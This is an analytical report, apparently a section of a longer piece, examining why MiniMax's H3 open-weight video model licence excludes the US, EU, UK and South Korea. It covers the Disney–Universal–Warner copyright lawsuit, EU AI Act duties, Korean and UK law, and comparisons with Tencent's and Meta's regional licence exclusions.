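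The follow-up is the better guide to the US exclusion because it is more specific and easier to check. MiniMax doesn't name the case, but it evidently means the one that Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery brought over Hailuo, its video service. MiniMax also says the exclusion means "not yet", which is clearer for a lawsuit than for regulation because a lawsuit eventually ends. But MiniMax would have little reason to admit American users unless it won the case or reached a settlement that covered H3.

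### What the studios allege

The studios sued on 16 September 2025 in the federal court for the Central District of California, which includes Los Angeles. All three were already suing Midjourney, an American AI image-generation company, as Axios reported in *Disney, NBCU, WBD sue Chinese AI firm MiniMax* (2025).

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery name three defendants in their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025): MiniMax, its Shanghai operating company Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology, and Nanonoble in Singapore. Apple's app store lists Nanonoble as the developer of the Hailuo app, and Nanonoble receives subscribers' payments. It is also the licensor of H3's weights, and was already a defendant when it excluded the US from the licence.

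Much of the studios' evidence consists of prompts and what Hailuo made from them. The word "Minions" was enough to produce Universal's yellow characters. "Darth Vader walking around the Death Star with a red lightsaber" produced a downloadable video of the Disney villain. The studios give similar examples for Bart Simpson, Batman, Shrek and dozens of others, and say the results often included costumes and backgrounds that were not in the prompt.

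The studios infer from these results that MiniMax trained Hailuo on their films. They allege that the company downloaded the films with automated tools, then filtered and reformatted them, making more copies along the way. They had no direct evidence of this when they sued, because MiniMax had not disclosed how it trained the model.

The advertising may be more damaging to MiniMax. The company promoted Hailuo as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and posted a video called "Superheroes will heal your soul", whose characters included Batman, Iron Man and Wonder Woman. In an Instagram post marked as a paid partnership, a user typed "Spider-man and Supergirl kissing in the park" into Hailuo, showed the resulting clip and urged viewers to download the app.

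The studios also argue that MiniMax could have prevented much of this by screening for famous characters when Hailuo processed users' prompts. Hailuo already blocked requests for nudity and violence, and by default it rewrote prompts before generating anything. The studios' lawyers sent MiniMax a list of infringed characters on 27 August 2025. The studios say they received no substantive reply, and they sued 20 days later.

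The studios want to recover their losses and MiniMax's profits or, if they prefer, statutory damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed. At that maximum, damages for about 530 works would equal MiniMax's 2025 revenue of $79 million. The studios also want an injunction, which threatens H3's weights more than damages would. It would stop MiniMax from copying their works and from offering Hailuo "without appropriate copyright protection measures".

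### Direct and secondary infringement

Under US law, a company infringes copyright directly if it copies, adapts, distributes or publicly shows a protected work without permission or a legal exception. It doesn't have to know that it is infringing, although knowledge can raise the damages.

The law firm Offit Kurman divides the claims against MiniMax into two types, and MiniMax could win on one but lose on the other. The first is that copying films to train a model is itself an infringement, whatever the model later produces. The second is that the model's outputs, such as a finished clip of Darth Vader, are infringing.

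Secondary infringement is responsibility for someone else's direct infringement. It has two main forms. A contributory infringer encourages or helps another person to infringe. A vicarious infringer profits directly from infringement that they have the right and ability to control.

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery mainly argue that MiniMax itself makes the infringing clips. They plead both forms of secondary liability as a fallback. If MiniMax replies that its subscribers make the clips, the studios will argue that it encouraged those subscribers through its advertising, could have blocked them, and took their money.

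### The May 2026 ruling

The studios had to deliver the court papers in China and Singapore, which specialists told them could take 8 to 24 months. In December 2025, before MiniMax had to answer the case, the judge threatened to dismiss it because 90 days had passed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*. MiniMax denied infringement in its Hong Kong listing document the same month, as MLex reported in *MiniMax rejects Hollywood copyright claims as it pushes for Hong Kong IPO* (2025).

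By April 2026 the defendants were asking the court to dismiss the case. They called it "entirely artificial", according to the case page *Disney Enterprises, Inc. et al v. Minimax et al* on Law360, a legal news service. Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, reported that Nanonoble also relied on *Cox*, a Supreme Court decision from March that limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement.

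Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. rejected the motions on 22 May. (Atlas Cloud's date of 26 May is wrong.) Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a law firm's summary of the order, gives his reasoning on three points:

- **Jurisdiction.** No single state could claim general authority over the defendants, so the judge looked at their contacts with the US as a whole. An application to register MINIMAX as an American trademark was enough at this stage.
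- **Characters.** Copyright protects sufficiently distinctive characters as well as the films they appear in, and the studios had identified dozens.
- **Infringement.** Images that the studios' lawyers had generated plausibly showed that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". The targeted advertising supported the contributory claim.

The order includes one of the studios' examples, an image of the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss of Shanghai Xiyu Jizki Tech* (2026). The judge wrote that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts" of infringement, MLex reported in *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026).

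The word "plausibly" matters because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss for failure to state a claim assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. Blumenfeld therefore did not find that MiniMax had infringed anything. The defendants' three grounds for dismissal did not include fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission and is often used to defend AI training.

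By July, Nanonoble had answered the claims and filed two counterclaims against the studios, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. As of early December, there was no sign of a judgment, settlement or injunction, or of the studios adding H3 to their case.

### What releasing the weights adds

The studios could make much the same claims about H3's hosted API as about Hailuo, but the downloadable weights would change some of them. The middle column below gives the studios' position on Hailuo. The right-hand column is inference, since no court has considered H3.

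| Claim | Hailuo, on MiniMax's servers | H3's downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: training | MiniMax copied films to train the model | Same claim, if it trained H3 on them |
| Direct: outputs | MiniMax makes and delivers the clips | Weaker: the user's computer makes them |
| Direct: distributing the model | Little risk while the files stay with MiniMax | New risk, if the weights contain copies of films |
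| Contributory | MiniMax advertised famous characters | Depends on how MiniMax promotes H3 |
| Vicarious | MiniMax can block users and profits from them | Weaker: little control and usually no fee |

Distribution is the main new risk. The studios argue that Hailuo's model "embodies" copies of their works because it can reproduce their characters on demand. If a court accepted this argument and applied it to H3, every download in the US could count as distributing copies of the studios' works, even if the user never generated their characters.

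US courts have not settled whether weights can be copies in this sense. A model doesn't store films frame by frame, and the studios would have to show that protected material can be recovered from H3 in particular. But the argument is plausible. Artists made a similar one against Stability AI, which had released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2024 a California federal judge let them pursue it, though that ruling too was only a refusal to dismiss.

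Releasing the weights also means giving up the filters that MiniMax can apply on its own servers, but that doesn't necessarily make it responsible for what users do. *Cox* may protect a company that merely supplies a useful product, knowing that some customers will misuse it. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that the studios, in their case against Midjourney, argue that the decision still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement. If they are right, MiniMax's advertising for H3 could matter more than its inability to police users. The vicarious claim would be harder to make because it depends on control that MiniMax gave up.

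An injunction would be the hardest problem, because people would still have the copies they had already downloaded. A court could order MiniMax to take H3 off Hugging Face, and MiniMax could do so within minutes. The order would bind MiniMax and those acting together with it, but generally not someone in Texas with no connection to the company who had downloaded the files in August. US courts can also order the destruction of infringing copies, but the studios would be unlikely to find everyone who has one.

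### Does the explanation hold up?

The timing supports MiniMax. The May ruling came ten weeks before the date on H3's licence, and by then MiniMax could no longer expect the American court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction. A lawyer advising Nanonoble that summer would have had good reason to object to licensing another video model to Americans.

The hosted API is harder to explain, because the suit concerns a hosted service and MiniMax kept selling one to Americans. If the company mainly wanted to avoid new copyright claims in the US, closing the API there would have removed the most obvious source of them. MiniMax says it can apply copyright measures on its own servers. This is a real difference, but it only helps if the measures work, and the studios sued partly because they found none that protected their characters on Hailuo.

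Revenue probably explains the rest. American customers pay for every clip they make through the API, while most users of the free weights pay nothing. MiniMax may therefore have thought both channels were risky and kept the one that made money, in which case its explanation would be incomplete but not false.

MiniMax's choice of Hugging Face is also awkward. If the danger is distributing the weights in the US, the download page is the place to prevent it. MiniMax put the files on an American company's site, where Americans could download them, and relied on the licence to forbid them from doing so. The page now requires users to request access, so MiniMax could turn Americans away, but there is no sign that it does.

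MiniMax has also undercut its promise to vet applicants from the excluded countries. Its developer relations lead told one user on the question-and-answer page that "apply will auto get access", according to Atlas Cloud. An automatic form can record who got the model and what they promised, but it can't check whether an applicant has built a filter for Disney characters.

The exclusion also doesn't match the reach of copyright. Treaties protect Disney's films in Brazil and Japan too, and a Japanese user can make an infringing video of Elsa as easily as an American can. The US stands out because MiniMax is already a defendant there and statutory damages can be very high. MiniMax's explanation therefore makes sense if the aim is to limit its own legal risk, but is much less convincing if the aim is to prevent infringement.

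### What the exclusion could do in court

Commentators on the Hailuo case have focused on MiniMax's marketing, which could count against the company under two Supreme Court decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. Blumenfeld's ruling on the contributory claim is consistent with that view. How a court would treat H3's licence can only be inferred.

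The exclusion would probably help MiniMax most on the question of intent. If the studios accused it of encouraging Americans to use the weights to infringe copyright, MiniMax could answer that it had given Americans no permission to use them. However, the licence already prohibits infringing uses everywhere, so MiniMax could make a similar argument without excluding anyone. A licence from August 2026 also would not undo Hailuo advertisements from 2024 and 2025.

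Excluding the US could also keep some uses outside American law. US copyright law generally doesn't apply to acts that take place entirely abroad. If a user in São Paulo makes a Spider-Man clip and shows it only in Brazil, Disney would normally have to rely on Brazilian law. By licensing H3 only for use outside the US, MiniMax can argue that any American use violated its terms.

A court generally makes one award of statutory damages per work, however many copies the defendant distributed, so halving American downloads would not halve the maximum. Excluding the United States might still persuade a court to choose a lower figure within the permitted range, and it could reduce any award based on the studios' actual losses.

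The exclusion would do little to stop American courts from having jurisdiction over MiniMax. The May ruling relied on a trademark application, which H3's licence does not withdraw, and MiniMax still has American API customers. The studios had also argued that MiniMax accepted American courts in Hailuo's terms of service, which sent disputes to the US or Singapore. H3's licence names Hong Kong instead, so it doesn't give the studios the same argument, but they never agreed to the licence and don't have to sue in Hong Kong.

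The exclusion would be weakest against a claim that the weights contain copies of films. Someone who hands out unauthorised copies of a film can't avoid liability by telling the recipients not to watch it. MiniMax might dispute who made the copy when an American downloaded the weights, or where it was made, but the licence would not settle either point. The exclusion also could not affect claims over past training or clips that Hailuo has already made.

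MiniMax published the weights on an American site while the studios were suing it, and wrote beside them that compliance would be much harder to ensure once they were released. The studios could cite this explanation as evidence that MiniMax knew the risk and released the model anyway.

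## Regulation and the exclusion of the EU, UK and South Korea

MiniMax attributes its exclusion of the EU, the UK and South Korea to changing regulation of AI-generated video. This explanation fits the EU best and the UK worst. Even in the EU, barring downloads did not free MiniMax from most of a model provider's legal duties, because it took those on when it started selling access to H3 on its own servers. The bar does more to protect MiniMax from rules on marking AI-generated clips and preventing sexual deepfakes, because users who have the model's weights can remove the safeguards those rules require.

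### What began on 2 August

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Several began to apply on 2 August 2026, the date on H3's licence.

| Date | AI Act | H3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models | |
| 31 July 2026 | | Hosted service opens |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties begins; new systems must mark synthetic media; users must disclose deepfakes | Date on the licence |
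| 3 August 2026 | | Weights released |
| 2 December 2026 | Older systems must mark synthetic media; bans begin on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material | |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems begin | |

The duties for general-purpose models, the Act's category for broadly capable AI, were already a year old when H3 came out. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For MiniMax, 3% of 2025 revenue is only about $2.4 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, roughly a fifth of that revenue.

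The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The delay matters little to H3 because a general video generator is not normally classed as high-risk. The same law added the bans on abuse imagery, and it took effect on 27 July, four days before H3 went on sale. It was therefore reasonable for MiniMax to write that the EU's requirements for video were still evolving.

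Enforcement started soon afterwards. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post by TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Some of the requests concerned copyright and transparency, and went particularly to companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

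On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" and mentioned recalling models as a last resort, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). There is no public sign that MiniMax received a request or a fine.

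### Whether H3 counts as a general-purpose model

According to a rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is likely to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. H3 can turn text into video, but MiniMax has not published the number of operations used to train it.

It is possible to estimate how much video would take H3 past the threshold. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. About 20 billion of H3's parameters, those outside the AdaLN branches, work on every token. A ten-second clip at 768 pixels comes to about 61,000 tokens, so:

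- 10²³ ÷ (6 × 20 billion) ≈ 830 billion tokens
- 830 billion ÷ 61,000 ≈ 14 million clips
- 14 million × 10 seconds ≈ 38,000 hours of video

The true figure is lower than 38,000 hours because attention layers do a lot of extra work that this rule leaves out, though training on smaller pictures would raise it. Either way, 38,000 hours is not much for a leading video model. MiniMax used more than a million hours of video to train M3, a language model that doesn't produce video. H3 therefore almost certainly passes the test.

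A model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many, is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also assess and reduce the large-scale dangers it could create. MiniMax has disclosed too little to tell whether H3 comes near that level.

### The missing training summary

Providers of general-purpose models have four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of that part of the Act, sets out. They must:

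- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give information to companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who opt out of having their work mined for data;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training, on an official template.

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act's preamble extends the copyright duty to models trained abroad, so MiniMax could not avoid it by training H3 in China.

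MiniMax has published the summary for at least one model, M3. *M3-the Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) names Nanonoble, the Singapore company that also licenses H3, as the provider, and Prighter, the firm Mätzler founded, as the EU representative. M3's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. MiniMax took material from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and ran its own web crawler from about April to December 2025.

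The summary would not help a film studio much. MiniMax named only types of website, such as patent repositories and government sites, when asked for the most relevant ones it had crawled. When asked whether it had licensed data from rights holders, it ticked "Other" and mentioned buying from third parties. The summary may also have been late, because providers have to complete the template before a model goes on the EU market, and MiniMax gave M3's market date as 1 June and the last update of version 1.0 as 22 July.

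If H3 is a general-purpose model, it needs its own summary, because its training data is different. On 1 August, the day after H3 went on sale, MiniMax's *Terms & Policy* page offered a summary only for M3. There is no sign that one for H3 has appeared since. MiniMax may believe that H3 falls outside the rules, or it may not have written the summary. That belief would be difficult to defend given the compute estimate. In either case, the licence does not remove the duty, which follows from selling H3 to Europeans through the API.

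MiniMax also ticked a box stating that it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The code's copyright chapter commits signatories to technical safeguards that stop a model from reproducing protected training material in its output. MiniMax could filter the output on its own servers, but for downloadable weights it would have to build the safeguard into the model.

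### The open-source exemption

The Act exempts a provider from drawing up the two sets of documentation and appointing a representative if the model has a free and open-source licence and the provider publishes its weights and basic information about its architecture and use. The provider must still produce the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

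H3's licence would not qualify for the exemption for free and open-source models. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) interprets "free and open-source" to mean that anyone has the right to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A model loses the exemption if any of these rights is missing, and H3's licence grants none of them in the EU. The Commission allows providers to verify who is downloading a model, but not to discriminate unfairly by country of origin.

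Removing the territorial ban would not be enough for the licence to qualify. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include requiring an extra licence above a certain number of users and requiring separate commercial licences for particular uses. MiniMax's $20 million threshold is based on revenue rather than user numbers, but has much the same effect. The ban on improving other AI models is also a problem, because the Commission accepts only proportionate safety limits on use, apart from terms on attribution and sharing.

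The paid API would not by itself disqualify H3, because a provider may sell a premium version alongside a free one if the free model remains fully usable.

MiniMax lost little by failing to qualify for the open-source exemption. It had already needed to prepare documentation and find a representative to sell M3 in the EU. The copyright policy and training summary are harder duties for a company accused of copying films, and they apply to open-source models too.

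### What barring the download changes

These duties apply whichever sales channel a provider chooses. The European Commission lists both API access and direct downloads as ways of placing a model on the EU market. A company that charges a customer in Lyon for H3 clips has placed H3 on that market, even if the customer is not allowed to download the weights.

The guidelines do give providers one reason to exclude the EU explicitly. Suppose a company in Singapore downloads H3, builds an editing app around it and sells the app in Germany. Normally MiniMax would count as the provider of the model inside the app. But if MiniMax has "clearly and unequivocally" ruled out use of the model on the EU market, including inside other companies' products, the Singapore company becomes the provider instead and would have to summarise training data it has never seen.

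MiniMax's territorial clause looks well suited to this rule, but the API weakens MiniMax's case. The Commission's test is whether the provider has excluded the model from the EU, and MiniMax has excluded only the downloadable weights. MiniMax could argue that the downloadable H3-Base is a different product from the three-stage hosted service, but this argument is weak because the hosted service also uses H3-Base. MiniMax also offers formal licences to European applicants, which weakens its case further because each licence permits use of the weights in the EU. However, the guidelines are the Commission's interpretation, and the EU's Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

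The Act's geographical reach may also explain why MiniMax's licence bars showing clips in the excluded countries. The Act covers foreign providers of AI systems if people in the EU use the systems' output, as Yicai reported in August. If a studio in Singapore sends an advertisement made with H3 to Berlin, MiniMax could face questions about a system it never supplied to Germany. Because the licence bars showing the advertisement there as well as using the weights, MiniMax could respond that it had prohibited this use, although no regulator has to accept that.

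### Marking clips

Companies whose AI systems generate video must mark it in a form that software can read, so that others can detect that it is artificial. According to *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, and later ones had to comply at once.

MiniMax opened H3's hosted service two days before the deadline, so it had four months to add marks. It released the weights a day after the deadline, so if it had offered them to Europeans as a new system, it would have had no grace period. MiniMax could have argued that H3 was already on sale, or that bare weights are a model and not yet a "system", which is what the marking rule covers. Both arguments were risky, and excluding the EU meant that MiniMax did not have to rely on them. There is no evidence that MiniMax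 chose its dates because of the deadline.

The marking itself should not have been hard for MiniMax as a host, because a host can add the mark to every clip before the customer receives it. China has required similar hidden labels on AI-generated media since September 2025, and Yicai reported that more than 180 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking and labelling by mid-August.

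A developer that distributes weights has no such control. MiniMax could put the marking step in the code it publishes, but users could delete it. It could instead train the visual decoder to hide a pattern in every frame. That would be harder to remove, but users can replace the decoder too, and a compact alternative is already available for H3.

Anyone who uses AI professionally to make deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. This duty took effect on 2 August without a grace period, so a German agency that uses the API to make a realistic clip of a real politician must tell viewers that the clip is artificial, regardless of any marks MiniMax adds.

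### Preventing sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

The new bans give MiniMax its best argument. Since 2 December, companies may not put an AI system on the EU market if it is meant to produce child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans also cover general systems if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without significant technical changes.

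H3 makes this a real danger because it can combine a person's photograph, a copied movement and a recorded voice. People who run H3-Base with their own prompts avoid MiniMax's moderation without modifying the model, so MiniMax could not easily blame the result on a user's technical changes.

The European Union addresses open releases in the preamble to its new law. It lists safeguards that would remain in a downloaded model, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse, as well as filters that need a host. It also makes the corrections that a provider owes after an abuse report depend partly on how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example. MiniMax would not have to control downloaded copies in ways it cannot, but it would have to show that the safeguards inside the weights were adequate, and it has not described any.

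The Act's largest fines are for banned systems, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The €35 million figure is about half of MiniMax's 2025 revenue. For companies of up to about MiniMax's size, the new law caps fines for failing to mark clips at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower. For MiniMax, that would be around $2.4 million.

The Commission's power to recall a model is another reason to keep the weights out of the EU, because MiniMax could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. An American injunction would raise the same problem.

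### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, six months before H3's launch. It covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users. Its main rules for a company like MiniMax are in three articles:

- **Labelling (Article 31).** Companies that provide generative AI must tell users beforehand that they are using it, and label the output as AI-generated. Realistic artificial sound, pictures and video need a notice that people can clearly recognise. For creative works, the notice may take a form that does not spoil the work.
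- **Safety (Article 32).** Developers of the very largest models must assess and manage risks. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times the EU's test for a general-purpose model, so H3 is very unlikely to reach it.
- **Local representative (Article 36).** Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint someone to answer to the government.

The South Korean government requires a company to appoint a representative if it has yearly revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) or an average of a million Korean users a day. MiniMax's revenue is well below the first threshold, but nearly all of it comes from AI, so the company would exceed the second unless only Korean sales count.

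As in the EU, the hosted service triggers these duties even if nobody in the country downloads the weights. MiniMax has to label the clips it sells to Koreans and, if it is large enough, appoint a representative. Releasing the weights in South Korea might also require MiniMax to ensure that clips made on other people's computers carry a label, because the labelling duty applies to companies that provide "generative AI" as well as services built on it. The duty could also be read as falling instead on the Korean company that offers H3 to the public.

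South Korea's penalties are too small to explain its exclusion. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the science ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which covers the whole period from H3's release to early December.

Korean criminal law is stricter about sexual deepfakes. In 2024, after a scandal over deepfakes shared on the messaging app Telegram, parliament raised the maximum sentence for making them to seven years and made it a crime to knowingly possess or watch them. These offences are aimed at individual users rather than companies that release general video models, but they show why likeness is a sensitive subject for an AI video company in Korea. MiniMax named no Korean law, so it is impossible to tell which of these rules it had in mind.

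### The United Kingdom

The UK had no equivalent of the AI Act in August 2026. No general AI law required a company selling a video model there to publish a training summary, appoint a representative or mark its clips. What MiniMax calls regulatory uncertainty in the UK mainly concerns copyright and intimate images.

Britain's copyright rules on AI training were unsettled. British law lets researchers copy works for data analysis without permission only for non-commercial purposes. The government had proposed a broader exception that would let AI companies train on works unless the owners opted out, and artists campaigned against it. Parliament then passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which left the law on training unchanged but required the government to report on the subject. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

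This uncertainty mostly concerns training in the UK, and there is no indication that MiniMax trained H3 there. For a Chinese developer, it matters more whether it can distribute weights in the UK after training on copyrighted works elsewhere. The High Court answered that question nine months before H3's release.

### *Getty Images v Stability AI*

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI over its image generator Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade publication Press Gazette that Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Getty kept its claim of secondary infringement, which in this case meant dealing in infringing copies that someone else had made abroad.

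Getty relied on a rule originally meant for things like pirated books and records. Under it, an imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights were such an article. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) describes the question for the court as whether importing and distributing the weights in the UK was unlawful on that basis.

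In her ruling of 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), so weights are not exempt merely because they are a file. But an infringing copy has to contain a copy of the work, and Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's pictures. Stability AI's use of copies to train them did not change this. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over its watermarks appearing in some generated images.

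The ruling helps anyone who wants to release a video model in the UK, but it does not protect every model. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* points out that a developer could still infringe by offering a model in the UK if someone proved that the model stored or reproduced protected images. As in the US, a film studio would have to show that protected material can be recovered from H3's weights.

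Getty then received permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The law firm CMS wrongly attributes the permission to Stability AI. Getty argues that an article can be an "infringing copy" even if it does not contain a copy of the work. If Getty wins, a model's weights could infringe solely because of how the developer trained them, and a company that trained on films without permission could be liable for every version it supplied in the UK. The judge saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models". The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled yet.

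The appeal gives MiniMax reason for caution, but it was an odd reason to exclude the UK and not, for example, Canada, where no court had yet ruled that such weights are lawful. German law was arguably riskier than UK law, because a week after the *Getty* ruling a Munich court found that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies inside the models. Getty's case might have gone differently there if the company could have shown that Stable Diffusion had memorised its pictures.

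British law on intimate images applies mainly to users. Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create, or ask someone to create, a realistic intimate image of an adult without their consent. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, also targeted AI tools made or adapted to produce child abuse images. A general model like H3 is not made for that purpose, though an altered version might be.

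### Control after release

MiniMax defends selling H3 in these markets by pointing out that it can control a hosted service but not released weights. This is a good defence for the rules on marking and abuse imagery, but not for those on documentation, the copyright policy or the training summary, which concern how MiniMax built H3 and not how customers use it. Filters also cannot change what was in the training data, so they would not help against Getty's argument if it succeeded on appeal. However, a hosted model whose weights never enter the UK might avoid the claim.

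The choice of countries is harder to defend. China has labelling rules for AI-generated media, and India introduced its own in February 2026, yet the licence allows people in both countries to run H3. The Applicable Territory also includes Norway, although the AI Act is meant to extend there through the European Economic Area. If the concern were that users can remove labels from clips they make at home, it would also apply in China, India and Norway.

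The EU exclusion still makes sense as a way to limit legal risk, because EU fines could take half of MiniMax's yearly revenue and most users pay nothing for the weights. South Korea's fines could not reach that level, and the UK had no comparable rules for model providers. A simpler explanation for excluding those two is that MiniMax adopted a list already in use, since Tencent had excluded the same three markets from its licences.

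## Earlier licences that excluded whole regions

Meta and Tencent both excluded whole regions from open-weight licences before MiniMax did. Meta barred EU-based developers from some of its models in September 2024, and by that December Tencent had excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. H3's licence follows Tencent's so closely that MiniMax almost certainly worked from it. MiniMax added the United States, which neither Meta nor Tencent had excluded.

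### Tencent's Hunyuan licences

Tencent, the Chinese company that owns WeChat, at first excluded only the EU, in the licence for its language model Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024. On 3 December, Tencent (2024) released the video generator HunyuanVideo under a licence that also excluded the UK and South Korea. Tencent (2025) kept all three exclusions for its 3D-object generator Hunyuan 3D 2.0 in January 2025. The licences for version 2.1 in June and HunyuanImage 3.0 in September have the same exclusions.

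Tencent's licence for HunyuanImage 3.0 gives no reason for the exclusions. South Korea's AI Basic Act is unlikely to be the reason, because parliament passed it on 26 December 2024, three weeks after Tencent excluded the country, though Tencent's lawyers may have been watching the bill.

Tencent's and MiniMax's licences restrict outputs in nearly the same words. Clause 5(c) of Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 licence forbids licensees to "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" the model, or its "Output or results", outside the permitted territory. The H3 clause that Atlas Cloud quotes has the same five verbs in the same order, and also covers "Outputs or results".

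The layout matches too:

| Subject | HunyuanImage 3.0 | H3 |
|---|---|---|
| Give recipients the licence | 3(a) | III.1 |
| Optional blog post about the model | 3(c) | III.3 |
| Permission for large companies | 4 | IV.1 |
| No improving other AI models | 5(b) | V.3 |
| No use or display outside the territory | 5(c) | V.4 |
| Users cover claims against the developer | 6(c) | VI.3 |
| Developer claims no rights in Outputs | 6(d) | VI.4 |
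| Hong Kong law and courts | 9 | IX |

The numbers differ only in the fifth section, where H3's are one higher, possibly because MiniMax added a clause or split one in two. This is strong evidence that MiniMax adapted Tencent's text. That would also help explain why H3's licence excludes the UK and South Korea, since both were already on Tencent's list. MiniMax may still have had its own reasons for keeping them.

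MiniMax changed some terms. Tencent requires a separate licence for companies with more than 100 million monthly users, whereas MiniMax's threshold depends on revenue. Tencent also requires services that run its model to name their real operator and state that Tencent has no connection with them. MiniMax instead wants services to display the name "MiniMax H3".

Tencent's ban is broader in one respect, because its definition of Output includes material that people make through a hosted service. A customer in Singapore who makes a picture with HunyuanImage on someone's website may therefore not be allowed to show it in Berlin. Customers of MiniMax's own API do not face that restriction.

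### Meta's exclusion of European developers

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold upcoming multimodal versions of Llama, its family of open-weight models, from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Multimodal models can process pictures as well as text.

Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta's difficulty was with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, not the AI Act. Meta wanted to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In June it was ordered to pause, and regulators then sent it dozens of questions. The UK has a nearly identical law, but Meta planned to release the model there because it was less uncertain about how UK regulators would apply the law. Tencent excluded the UK less than five months later.

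Meta released Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024 under a licence that grants "worldwide" rights. A separate document, Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable Use Policy*, withholds those rights for multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU (roughly, those whose permanent home is there) and companies with their principal place of business there. The exclusion does not apply to people who only use a product that contains the model.

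Meta repeated the clause for Llama 3.3, but it had nothing to apply to because that model handles only text, which Meta's account confirmed when a user asked in ptrdvn's *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* The Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, were all multimodal, so Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* keeps EU-based developers from using any of them.

Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains who counts as EU-based. A company with its principal place of business outside the EU may let developers in its EU office work with the models. Someone who lives in the EU and works directly for a non-EU company may use them for that job, but not for personal projects. A non-EU company that belongs to an EU-based group may also use the models, as long as its EU-based affiliates take no part in developing or distributing the product.

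A company's legal structure can therefore matter more than where its engineers work. Engineers in Berlin may build with Llama 4 if a California company employs them directly, but not if a German subsidiary does.

The results are often the reverse of those under H3's standard licence:

| Case | Llama 4 | H3 |
|---|---|---|
| A California company's own staff develop with the model in Berlin | Allowed | Barred |
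| A Berlin company's staff do so at its Tokyo branch | Barred | Allowed |
| A German tourist runs the model for fun in Tokyo | Barred | Allowed |
| A Singapore company runs the model in an app it sells in Berlin | Allowed | Barred |

Meta's rule puts European developers at a disadvantage but lets European customers use what foreign competitors build. If MiniMax had adopted the same rule, the Singapore studio in the earlier example could have shown its advertisement in Berlin.

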